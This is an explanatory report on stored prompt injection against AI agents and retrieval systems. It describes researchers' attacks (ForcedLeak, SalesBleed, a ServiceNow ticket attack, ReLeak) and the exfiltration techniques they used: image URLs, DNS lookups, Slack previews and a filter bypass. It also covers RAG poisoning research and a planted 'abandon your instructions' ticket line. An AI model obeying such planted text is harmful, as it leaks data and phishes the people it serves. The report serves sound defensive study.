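# Stored prompt injection in wikis, knowledge bases and CRM records, and how it compares with stored cross-site scripting

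## What stored prompt injection is, and the web attack it is named after

Stored prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into a knowledge store, which is any lasting collection of text that the model consults, such as a company wiki, a help centre or a set of customer records. The page, comment or record that contains the instructions is a planted entry. Later, someone else asks an innocent question, the software fetches the planted entry because it looks relevant, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions. Researchers have demonstrated the attack on commercial products, including Salesforce's customer-record software. It is named after stored cross-site scripting, a much older attack on websites in which a visitor's browser runs a script that an attacker left in the site's database.

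### Why text meant as data can act as an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. The application around the model assembles that sequence afresh for every reply. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the assembly as a function. Without their indices for session and step, it is

*C = A(I, H, p, q)*

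Here *C* is the context, everything the model is given at that moment. *I* is the system instructions, the developer's standing orders about what the assistant is for and how it should behave. *H* is the history of the current session, *q* is the user's current request, and *p* is the stored text the application has fetched. *A* is the procedure that joins these four. When the victim of a stored attack types a question, the attacker controls only some part of *p*.

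Applications do put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the system instructions more weight than the rest. But the markers are part of the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, most models have no mechanism that separates the user's instructions from the developer's. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser maker Brave, describes a broader collapse of the boundary between instructions and data inside a shared context. Running the model on the user's own machine rather than in the cloud does not restore that boundary.

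In *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, traces the underlying fault back to the American telephone network, which used a 2600 Hz tone as a control signal on the same line that carried callers' voices. A customer with the right whistle could also produce the tone, and the network acted on it.

Prompt injection is the language-model version of this. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, attributes it to joining instructions and data so that the underlying engine cannot tell them apart. The demonstration that made the attack known used a translation task. The prompt asked for a French translation of some English text, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a fixed phrase, which the model followed. Jon Cefalu had reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and Riley Goodside published it that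 September. Selvi tried several rewordings on the GPT-3 of the time and found that some worked while the model translated others into French, so even the early attacks succeeded only some of the time. Selvi also observed that models had no equivalent of the parametrised query, which keeps a user's input separate from a database command. Three years later, CERT.at had still not seen one.

### Retrieval and agents

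Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way for stored text to get into *p*. The system stores each piece of text with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for the question, finds the stored pieces with the nearest embeddings, and adds their text to the prompt for the model to answer from. NVIDIA gives the example of an assistant that knows people's favourite books. An attacker adds a line to the assistant's file that resembles a likely question, says all other information is out of date, and names one book as everyone's favourite. When a user then asks about a particular reader, the assistant names the attacker's book. The example is an illustration, not a measured test, but it shows how an attacker can exploit retrieval by guessing likely questions, since the system selects text for its closeness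 to the question.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as database queries or email. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, teaching material from a web-security company, describes the usual loop. The model returns a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, so the model reads tool results in the same conversation as everything else. In PortSwigger's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the email contains a request to forward all mail to a third person, and the model calls the function that creates a forwarding rule.

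An early experiment by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, reported in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), shows how using an agent can change the result of a stored prompt injection. They built a job advertisement website with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database. Anyone could submit an advertisement through a web form, which made the form a write path, a route by which text enters the knowledge store. One advertisement included text saying, in effect, that the true answer was that there were no vacancies. When another user asked for the job descriptions, a chatbot limited to one database query per question gave the false answer in all 30 trials. An agent that could run several queries gave it in 60 per cent of trials; otherwise it left the planted advertisement out or listed it with the rest.

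So the agent was harder to trick into giving a false answer, but it could do far more damage. A second planted advertisement led it to replace the email address on another user's account with the attacker's, which is enough to take over the account. The agent then reran the original query and answered the user's question, leaving the planted advertisement out of the list. This attack worked every time. It needs at least two queries, so it could not work on the single-query chatbot. The model was GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so the percentages are no guide to current systems, but the sequence of events is still standard for this kind of attack.

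### Direct or indirect, and for how long

Writers mostly classify prompt injections by how the instructions reach the model. In a direct injection, the attacker types them into the model's input, for example as a message to a chatbot. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the application fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, which was serious because text in a fetched source affects other people's sessions, whereas people had previously mainly attacked the chatbot they were using. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* reports the researchers' early example of a compromised Wikipedia page on Albert Einstein, which a chatbot might read when someone asks about Einstein.

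The route an injection takes does not determine how long it lasts. A session is one bounded run of an application, with a temporary context that disappears when the run ends, and many injections disappear with it. Greshake and colleagues tested one that persisted. They gave a chat application built on GPT-4 a simple store for notes, as a stand-in for long-term memory, and exposed the model to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then followed the attacker's instructions again. The tools and content were mock-ups, so the test shows that an injection can outlast a session but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

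Duration and route are independent, and Xie and colleagues set them out in a two-by-two table. They call the lasting kind cross-session stored prompt injection.

| Route | Ends with the session | Outlives the session |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct prompt injection | Direct cross-session stored prompt injection |
| Indirect | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect cross-session stored prompt injection |

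The top left cell covers a user who talks a chatbot out of its rules for one conversation. The bottom left covers a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV that a recruiter pastes into a chatbot once. The top right covers injections that are direct and lasting, such as when a customer persuades a support bot to save a note on the customer's account, and the note later steers the assistant of an employee who opens the account. The memory experiment of Greshake and colleagues belongs in the bottom right when the first injection comes from a fetched page.

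Xie and colleagues divide a lasting attack into four stages, all of which must happen for it to succeed. Injection brings the text into the system. Persistence keeps the text, or a summary that preserves its effect, beyond the session. Incorporation puts it into the context of a later session, and in activation the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker they assume has no special access, uses only the system's normal interfaces, and doesn't need to know the later question or be present when it is asked.

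In the scheme Xie and colleagues describe, the attack begins in a session of the agent, whose ordinary behaviour then writes the text into lasting storage. A wiki page edited by hand is a common case that fits less neatly, because the text gets there without an agent session. The later user would find the two cases hard to tell apart, so it makes sense to call both stored.

### Cross-site scripting

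Cross-site scripting (XSS) exploits the same confusion of data and instructions in web pages. HTML, the language they are written in, mixes text for display with tags that control the browser, and one kind of tag encloses a script for the browser to run. According to the definition in *A Survey on Cross-Site Scripting Attacks* (2009), the attacker's script runs in the victim's browser "within the context of trust" of the attacked site, so the browser treats it as the site's own. A site's own scripts can often read the cookies that keep a visitor logged in. When they can, the attacker's script can copy those cookies, which the attacker can use to enter the site as the visitor.

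Invicti, a web-security vendor, illustrates stored cross-site scripting with code for an online shop that has a comment field under each product. The site saves each comment in a database without checking it and later inserts it into the product page, again without checking it. An attacker submits a comment containing a script, which then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page until somebody removes the comment. The best-known case is the Samy worm of 2005, a MySpace user's prank, which Invicti says reached over a million victims within 20 hours.

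Now suppose the shop saves nothing and only shows a preview that repeats the comment from the request. The script runs only in the browser that sent the request, so the attacker has to get each victim to send such a request, typically with a prepared link. This is called reflected XSS. CERT.at gives the example of a search box whose results page repeats the search term.

Blind XSS is a type of stored XSS in which the script runs on a page the attacker can't see. The attacker submits the comment from outside, and it goes to a moderation queue or a complaints screen in the shop's back office. The script runs with an employee's access rights when the employee opens that page, perhaps days later. Of the three forms, blind XSS most resembles a planted customer record, which also comes from outside and takes effect when an employee's assistant reads it.

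Two standard defences against cross-site scripting are output encoding and a Content Security Policy. Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with harmless equivalents when the site inserts text into a page, so the browser displays a script as text instead of running it. A Content Security Policy is a list of permitted sources that a site sends with a page, and the browser refuses scripts, images and other material from anywhere else. The policy also has some use against prompt injection. In his conference slides *New Important Instructions*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recommends it for cases in which an injected model writes image links into its answer.

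### How the attack got its name

The comparison with XSS goes back to the first half of 2023, and the earliest explicit instance appears to be Rehberger's. *AI Injections*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, likens prompt injection to SQL injection and XSS, and adds in parentheses that its direct and indirect variants resemble reflected and stored XSS. The post cites the study by Greshake and colleagues under its first title, so it was written after the study came out in February 2023 and probably before the May revision. Greshake and colleagues themselves, in the revised text, describe their memory attack in malware terms such as persistence, worms and remote control.

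In August 2023 Pedro and colleagues described a stored attack, in which text enters through a form, waits in a database and acts on other users. They called it indirect and compared it to SQL injection. The phrase "stored prompt injection" is in the title of NVIDIA's post, which seems to date from about the same time, since a companion post is dated 3 August 2023. NVIDIA contrasts an injection whose effect is "reflected back" to the user who issued it with one in the knowledge store, which can affect the answers that all users get, and names wikis and code repositories as places where an attacker might plant text. The post draws parallels with buffer overflows and SQL injection but does not mention cross-site scripting. The comparison with cross-site scripting and the name therefore seem to have been published separately, some months apart. In 2026 Xie and colleagues presented a "new threat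 vector" inspired by stored XSS. Their formal definition was new, but the idea and the name were about three years old.

Meanwhile, usage had become loose. A companion guide from NVIDIA refers readers to the post on stored injection for more about indirect injection, as though the terms were interchangeable. Embrace The Red uses "second order" to mean indirect, while in web security it usually describes input that an application first saves and only later mishandles. The 2009 survey uses "persistent" to mean stored, but Greshake and colleagues use "persistence" for an injection that gets itself copied into a model's memory. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* uses "stored prompt injection" for an attack that alters the custom instructions in someone's ChatGPT account, a field whose contents the model is supposed to follow anyway. PortSwigger counts the poisoning of training data as indirect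 injection, although poisoning changes the model itself rather than the text in its context.

From here on, this report uses the term in a narrower sense. Stored prompt injection means instructions planted in a lasting data source, which a model reads later while serving someone else's request. Reflected prompt injection means instructions that arrive with a single request and affect only that request. An indirect injection can be either. A CV containing such instructions carries a reflected injection when a recruiter pastes it into a chatbot once, but a stored one when the recruiter files it in an applicant database that an assistant searches.

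## How planted text gets in: documented attacks on customer records, tickets and company wikis

A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV doesn't have to break into the company's applicant database, because the company invited people to send CVs. Most write paths are similar. Companies opened them to collect enquiries, complaints and documents, and later connected a language model to the systems that store those texts.

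### Who can write to a knowledge store

A public web form is the easiest way to plant text. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and sales. Its standard Web-to-Lead feature connects a form on a company's public website to those records. A visitor without an account can enter a name, an employer and a message, which the software files directly in the CRM as a lead, meaning a possible customer for the sales staff to follow up. The form in the job-advertisement experiment by Pedro and colleagues worked in much the same way.

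Email is nearly as open, since the attacker needs only an address. Many helpdesk systems turn every message to a support address into a ticket, and when an assistant can search an employee's mailbox, the mailbox becomes a knowledge store. Comments usually require a login, but customers often have one. Someone who has opened a ticket can generally add to it after an employee has looked at the first message and found nothing odd. A less obvious route is to share a document with an employee. If the company's search tool indexes files from outside, the assistant may find the document when it looks for an answer.

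Some companies also copy outside web pages, such as a supplier's manual, into their index on a schedule so that the assistant can answer from them. Anyone who can edit the supplier's page can then change what is in the index, and the company may never notice. A wiki normally accepts edits only from employees and contractors, so an outside attacker would need a stolen account.

Agents also write some stored text themselves. They keep notes, such as summaries of earlier conversations or facts about a customer, and read them again in later sessions. An agent that reads an attacker's text once may copy the instructions in it into these notes, as Greshake and colleagues showed with a mock-up of an agent's memory. Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents, later presented attacks on commercial assistants at the Black Hat conference in the United States. Morgan's report on the findings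 describes attackers persisting in an agent's memory, which let them control the agent for a long period.

### What the writer may do and what the reader may do

Someone who submits a web form can add a row to a table of leads but can't read the other rows. The agent that reads the row later can usually read the whole table, and often other tables too, because it has the access of the employee it works for. An attacker with no account plants an entry mainly to get the agent to follow instructions using that access.

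Ordinary access control doesn't stop this attack because it checks whoever makes the request, and the request for customer data comes from the employee's agent, which is authorized to make it. The log-in page and password policy don't stop it either, since the attacker doesn't log in.

How far the gap extends depends on whose permissions the agent uses. In many products, the agent has the permissions of the person who asked the question. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes this arrangement in ServiceNow, a platform for support tickets and other business processes, and notes that the person who triggers an agent there is often an administrator. Other products give the agent its own credentials. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) describes an Anthropic agent in Slack, the workplace messaging service, that uses shared credentials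 an administrator sets up for a whole workspace or for one private channel. Tenable discusses how to configure this access rather than stored attacks, but with shared credentials, an employee with few permissions could ask an innocent question and trigger a planted instruction that runs with more access than the employee has.

Sometimes no employee is involved. Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a copy of a McKinsey customer-service agent and connected it to a Salesforce test database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the researchers then attacked the agent and extracted complete customer records. Companies give such agents access to internal records so that they can answer questions from strangers.

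### Text that people don't see

A model often receives only the text of a document, which the application has extracted from the file or web page without its colours, font sizes or positions. The model can therefore read words that a person looking at the screen can't, such as white letters on a white background or a line in a font too small to read. Files also contain text that programs don't normally display, such as comments in a web page's source or a document's metadata. Some Unicode characters are invisible on the screen but still reach the model as tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a guide from the internet-infrastructure company Akamai, describes such hidden instructions as lying dormant in an outside source until a model processes it for a user who doesn't know they are there.

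Length can hide text just as well. The Description field of Salesforce's web form accepts about 42,000 characters, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team. That is room for roughly 7,000 English words. An employee who opens the record may look at only the first few lines, but an agent that fetches the field can read all of it.

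Attackers often don't need to hide their instructions. People ask an assistant to summarise a lead or sort a queue of tickets because they don't want to read the text themselves, so they may never see even visible instructions. Hiding them probably matters more on a wiki page or in a shared document, where colleagues still read the original.

### ForcedLeak

The two best-documented attacks on customer records both involve Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with CRM data. Noma Security, an AI security company, found the earlier one in 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS scale for software flaws. It was first rated 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

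The attacker fills in a company's Web-to-Lead form and puts the instructions in the Description field. Salesforce saves the lead, and nothing more happens until an employee asks Agentforce about the lead, as sales staff ordinarily do. Agentforce fetches the record, including the description, and the model follows the instructions as if they were part of the employee's request.

Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces the planted text, a short numbered list. The first item was a question about the number of leads, which any salesperson might ask. The second was a question about mixing colours, which has nothing to do with sales. Noma's researchers tested the limits of what the agent would respond to (Dataconomy, 2025), and an off-topic question is a simple way to do that. The third item was a request for the email addresses of all the leads. The last was a request for a picture at the end of the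 answer, with those email addresses written into the picture's web address.

The attacker gets the data through the picture. When a chat window displays an answer that contains an image, the browser requests the image from the server named in its address. The request includes the rest of the address, so whoever runs the server can read anything the agent has written there. The employee doesn't click on anything. The technique is older than Agentforce. Zenity dates it to June 2023, when Rehberger used it to get data out of a Bing chatbot, and lists several later attacks on other products.

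Salesforce's defence against it was a Content Security Policy that limited the sources from which the browser would load images. But one domain on the list of permitted sources had expired and was available for anyone to register. The researchers bought it for $5, a price that The Register (2025) also reports, and the policy then allowed images from a server they controlled. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the list identified trusted parties by domain name, so the domain remained permitted after its owner changed.

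Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and began enforcing a control named Trusted URLs on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Trusted URLs is a list of permitted web addresses for the output of Salesforce's agents, so that an agent under an attacker's influence can't send data to an arbitrary server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also took back control of the expired domain.

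It is unclear whether anyone used the flaw before then. The Register reports that Salesforce declined to answer when asked whether attackers had abused it and whether customer data had leaked. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, cites Noma as saying that any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on might have been affected, particularly if its agents regularly processed leads from outside.

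Dataconomy also reports that ForcedLeak has been described as the equivalent of cross-site scripting for AI. It most closely resembles blind XSS, although the attacker wrote English sentences instead of a script.

Both of Salesforce's changes dealt with where agents could send data. A spokesperson quoted by Salesforce Ben said the patches prevent agents' output "from being sent to untrusted URLs". A stranger could still put text in the Description field, and the agent would still read it when an employee asked about the lead. Salesforce called the security of prompt injection a complex and evolving area, which was fair, since customers had bought the agent to work on leads and Salesforce couldn't simply keep leads away from it.

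### SalesBleed

The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that the company Capsule Security found a way to extract corporate data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms, and that both vendors had issued patches. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

Zenity Labs published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026, one day short of a year after ForcedLeak became public. Like ForcedLeak, the attack used Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form to plant its text. It only required an employee to ask Agentforce to deal with the new lead. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, stresses that the attacker did not have to log in to the victim's Salesforce system and that no employee had to click on anything.

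The planted text then directed the agent to other records. Salesforce keeps companies that a business deals with in a table named Accounts, separate from Leads. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the General CRM subagent, which handled the request in Zenity's test environment, had access to both tables. A stranger's entry in one table therefore led to the loss of data from the other, including company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The researchers noted that the instructions could have requested any data the subagent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes contacts. How much a company stood to lose would depend on the access it had given the agent.

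To get the data out, the attacker had to get past Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. It checks the agent's answer for links and images and blocks those that lead to domains outside the trusted list. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, the check mishandled some domain endings (the part of an address such as ".com") and some special sequences of characters, so it didn't recognise addresses containing them and let them through. The employee's browser, which has its own rules for reading addresses, recognised the text as the address of an image and requested the image from the attacker's server.

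ForcedLeak worked because the list included a domain that should not have been there. SalesBleed would have worked even with a perfect list, because the fault was in an earlier step, where the software identifies the addresses in a text and the domain each one belongs to. If the filter and the browser parse the text differently, an attacker can write an address that passes the filter and still works in the browser.

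Antipov describes the data leaving in the browser's request for the image, while Poireault describes it leaving through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the server behind a name. The two accounts are compatible, because a browser has to look up the server's name before it can request an image. That lookup normally ends at a directory server that the domain's owner chooses. If the agent has written customer data into the name, the lookup delivers the data even if the image never loads.

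Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content when the request containing the data had already been sent. Such a warning would be worse than none, because it would give the employee reason to think that the defence had worked.

Zenity found another way to extract data through Slack, which many companies connect to Agentforce. Slack fetches links posted in messages to show previews of the pages. If the agent posts a link to an attacker's server with customer data in the URL, Slack sends that data to the server as soon as the message appears. Because Slack makes the request, a Content Security Policy in an employee's browser would not block it.

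The last part of SalesBleed involved phishing rather than data theft. Agentforce had an action for replying to Slack threads, and it could post replies without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the process. A planted lead could therefore make the company's own agent post a message meant to trick its readers into giving away passwords or opening a harmful link. Colleagues would see a reply from a tool they used every day, in a thread they already trusted, although a stranger had supplied its content through a form on the public website.

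Zenity reported this to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the bypass of Trusted URLs on 18 August, whereas Antipov and 三村 both say the fix was confirmed on 19 August. Salesforce may have finished the work one day and Zenity checked it the next. The researchers confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now showed who was behind them, and on 21 September, 16 weeks after the report, that the whole chain no longer worked. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default. 三村 notes that the flaws have no CVE number, the identifier the industry usually uses to track a vulnerability, and that the public material contains no confirmed case of real abuse.

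As 三村 also points out, Trusted URLs is one layer of protection and was never a way to prevent prompt injection. The 2026 fixes repaired that layer and added others, but again left open the route by which planted text gets in. Zenity argues that the same risk exists in any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. Willison calls a closely related combination the "lethal trifecta" and classed ForcedLeak as a standard example of it. If that analysis is right, each repair to the filter removes one technique, and the next attacker needs only one more address that the filter misreads.

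### Support tickets

Support tickets are a good place to plant text because they put a stranger's words in front of someone who can act on them. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, demonstrated this with Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, before SalesBleed. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how an attacker creates support cases that look harmless but contain instructions. When a sales representative asks a routine question, such as what the latest cases are, the agent reads those instructions along with the cases. In the demonstration, the attacker changed the company's records so that later messages to customers would go through the attacker's domains, rather than copying data once.

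Aaron Costello, who leads business software research at the security company AppOmni, found a similar problem in ServiceNow in late 2025. ServiceNow lets specialised AI agents work together. One might read a support ticket while another looks up customer records and a third updates the system. Costello's test ticket contained an instruction for any AI agent that read it to abandon its existing instructions and email him sensitive data from somebody else's ticket.

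The agent that read the line had a simple job, such as sorting tickets into categories, and might not have been able to carry out the request on its own. But it could call on other agents, including one that could send email and one that could read customer records, and AdExchanger reports that it did. Limiting each agent to a few tools therefore gave less protection than it might seem to, because the agent that read text from strangers could use the other agents' tools by calling on them. The work ran with the permissions of whoever had triggered the first agent.

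ServiceNow didn't treat this as a vulnerability. After Costello demonstrated it to the company's security team and sent them a draft of his article, they replied that the system was operating "as designed". The company updated its documentation and sent customers an email, crediting Costello and AppOmni, about the risks of letting agents communicate, but it left the feature on by default. By contrast, it quickly fixed another flaw AppOmni found, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher and which allowed an attacker to impersonate an account holder whose email address they knew.

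The company's position has some logic. BodySnatcher worked because the software let in someone who had not proved who they were. In the ticket attack, every agent did something it was allowed to do, for a user who was allowed to ask for it, so there was no faulty check to repair. Costello thought the only real fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, but he conceded that this would undercut the automation customers were paying for. In practice, he demanded only that the feature stay off until companies switched it on themselves.

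That seems reasonable, because "as designed" describes the software from the vendor's point of view. The customer who kept the default setting had probably not decided that anyone who could open a ticket should be able to direct an agent that sends email. A vendor can also add human approval without giving up automation entirely. In response to SalesBleed, Salesforce required confirmation for risky Slack actions and let the agent do the rest on its own.

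### Mailboxes, documents and wikis

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that uses an employee's email and files as its knowledge store. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three ways an outsider could use an email to steal data through Copilot. The researchers work for Cato Networks, a network-security company. In 2025, some of them found EchoLeak, an earlier attack of the same kind on Copilot, while working at Aim Security, which Cato later bought.

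An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which the employee doesn't have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot processes the email along with other material, and the instructions make it collect confidential information that the employee can access. Microsoft has defences against this kind of attack, which it calls cross-prompt injection, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they failed to prevent the attacks. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails, so they could try many versions.

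The three attacks differ in how the data gets out. One put the data in an image address, as ForcedLeak did, but Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the image and passed the data to the attacker. In another, Copilot created a document containing a harmful link, and Microsoft's background systems opened the link while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The third used the closed environment in which Copilot runs Python code, which is supposed to have no access to the outside network. The researchers found ways around that restriction and sent the data directly. They did not run all three attacks together, though an attacker could use any one of them if the others failed.

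With Slack's previews, Bing and Microsoft's document processing, a large company's server made the request that carried the data away, whereas in ForcedLeak the employee's browser made it. A business that monitors or restricts its employees' browsers would have had little chance of seeing or stopping the server requests.

Microsoft closed the route through the code environment on 17 September 2026, the one through documents on 11 November and the one through images on 15 November. Cato published on 3 December and said it knew of no affected customers. By then, only the code environment flaw had a public entry in the vulnerability databases, with a severity of 8.6.

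None of these demonstrations began with a page on a company wiki, but the same steps would work there. Since a wiki usually requires an account, the attack would exploit differences in permissions between colleagues. For example, a contractor may be able to edit pages about one project, while the finance director who asks the assistant about that project can see the payroll. An attacker who took over the contractor's account could read only what the contractor can, but could plant a page instructing the finance director's assistant to fetch much more.

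A wiki can also receive a stranger's text indirectly. For example, a support agent might write help articles from resolved tickets. If a ticket contains instructions and the agent carries them into an article, they move from a place where anyone can write to one where only employees can. The article would then appear to come from inside the company, and a reader who trusts wiki pages more than tickets would trust the instructions too much. Under Xie and colleagues' scheme, this counts as persistence even if the agent rewords the instructions.

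### The cases compared

All of the attacks above were demonstrations by researchers. They prove that the attacks were possible in the configurations tested, but don't show how many companies used those configurations or whether any criminal had found the attacks first. The researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make them sound alarming. The vendors' responses are better evidence, because Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products and ServiceNow disputed only whether the behaviour was a flaw.

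| Case | Who could write | What the model read | What left | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Anyone, through a public web form | The Description field of a lead | Email addresses of leads | Enforced Trusted URLs and took back the expired domain |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce, 2026 | Anyone, through the same kind of form | A lead | Company names, deal sizes and email addresses; the agent could also post phishing messages in Slack | Repaired Trusted URLs; Slack now shows who is behind a message, and risky actions need confirmation |
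| ServiceNow agents, 2025 | Anyone able to put text in a ticket | A line in a support ticket | Data from another person's ticket, by email | Updated the documentation and warned customers; the feature stayed on by default |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Anyone who could email an employee | An email in the employee's mailbox | Confidential information within the employee's access | Patched all three exits between September and November |

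## How one planted entry reaches many later queries

The planted lead in ForcedLeak could affect only an employee who asked about that lead. A planted wiki page can affect anyone whose question makes the assistant fetch it, including people who don't know the page exists. The number of people affected depends on how the software chooses text for the model's context and how well the attacker can predict that choice.

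### From the store to the context

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from a stored text to an answer into six stages: original sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, answer generation and delivery. An attacker who plants text before indexing doesn't need to act again, because the company's own software performs every later step.

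Indexing starts by cutting each document into passages, and the software then searches for passages, not whole documents. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used passages of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, which split a copy of Wikipedia into 47,778,385 passages. If one passage of a planted page matches a question and the instruction is in the next, the search may return the match without the instruction. The attacker therefore has to fit the matching text and the instruction into one passage or repeat the instruction down the page.

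A model called an encoder produces the embeddings, both of the stored passages and of each new question, and the software scores a passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. A common score is the dot product,

*s(q, t) = E(q) · E(t)*

where *q* is the question, *t* is a passage and *E* is the encoder. The software multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Other systems use cosine similarity, which first scales both embeddings to the same magnitude so that only their direction counts.

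The software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Geng and colleagues tried *k* values of 5, 10 and 20. To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to score higher than the *k*-th best genuine passage for that question. This may be difficult on a subject with thirty wiki pages, but on a subject the wiki barely covers, even a loosely related passage can be retrieved.

Finally, the application adds the chosen passages to the prompt, where the planted one stands next to the genuine ones in the same format.

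The software searches the same index for each new question. The attacker writes the passage once, and every user's searches cover it unless the software excludes documents that the user isn't allowed to open.

### Text that loads without a search

Applications also put some text into the context without searching for it. An assistant may load a pinned page, such as the rules for answering customers, at the start of every session. A sales assistant may load the notes on an account whenever someone opens that account, and many agents read their saved memory before they start work. Text in these places is loaded even if it doesn't resemble the user's question, and no better match can displace it. The hard part for the attacker is getting text into these places. Few people can edit a page that every session loads, but a customer may be able to add a note to their own account by asking a support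 bot to save it.

Database queries instead choose records by fields such as date. If an employee asks for the latest support cases, the agent retrieves the newest ones, including a recently planted case, whatever its text is about. The attacks on leads and tickets described above therefore didn't need wording that matched a question. If the agent filters by product, region or urgency, the attacker can often pick the right value from a menu on the web form.

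A record like this usually reaches few requests, because newer cases soon push it off the list and staff close the old ones. The attacker can compensate by submitting more records.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for attacks using text retrieved by a search. The planted passage must rank among the top *k* for the question (the retrieval condition), and it must make the model give the answer the attacker wants (the generation condition). To meet the generation condition, they looked for passages that produced that answer when the model had nothing else to read, reasoning that such passages would probably also work among others.

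The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is an excellent match for the question, but it doesn't contain an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts,

*P = S ⊕ I*

where ⊕ means joining texts together, *S* gets the passage into the top *k* and *I* changes the answer. They had GPT-4 write *I*, a false account of about 30 words that supported a wrong answer, and had it try again if the account didn't work. For *S*, an attacker with no access to the encoder could simply use the question, word for word.

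PoisonedRAG tested this attack on three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each collection and five planted passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions, respectively. PaLM 2 is long obsolete, but the experiment also covered passages that were written only to be retrieved or only to steer the model's answer. In the smallest collection, planted copies of the bare question filled the context but produced the wrong answer only 3 per cent of the time. Text optimised to control the model, with nothing to attract the search, never reached the context.

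The headline figures came from a set-up that favoured the attacker, though. The attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five, so between 89 and 100 per cent of the passages given to the model came from the attacker, and little or nothing contradicted the planted answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) plants only one text per question, a harder task, and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

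PoisonedRAG also plants false statements, whereas stored prompt injection plants instructions. The retrieval condition is the same for both, but the generation condition differs, because a model may repeat a false statement yet not follow an instruction. For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested an instruction that quoted the question and told the model what to answer, and it worked for 62, 93 and 71 per cent of the questions in the three collections. To be retrieved, an instruction also needs text that matches what people ask. When Geng and colleagues planted instructions without such text, the search returned none of them in any of their four collections.

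### Planting for questions that nobody has asked yet

An attack that depends on the exact wording of a question is of little use against a company wiki, where employees phrase the same question in dozens of ways. Much of the later work removes that requirement. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 31 cover attacks meant to have a broad effect, such as steering answers to unknown future questions or extracting records the attacker doesn't know about in advance. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

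Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, replaced the known question with a sample of questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter. Their attacker wants a passage *p* that scores well on average over the sample *Q*. With the dot product, the average of the scores equals the score against the average:

*(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(p) = [(1/|Q|) Σ E(q)] · E(p)*

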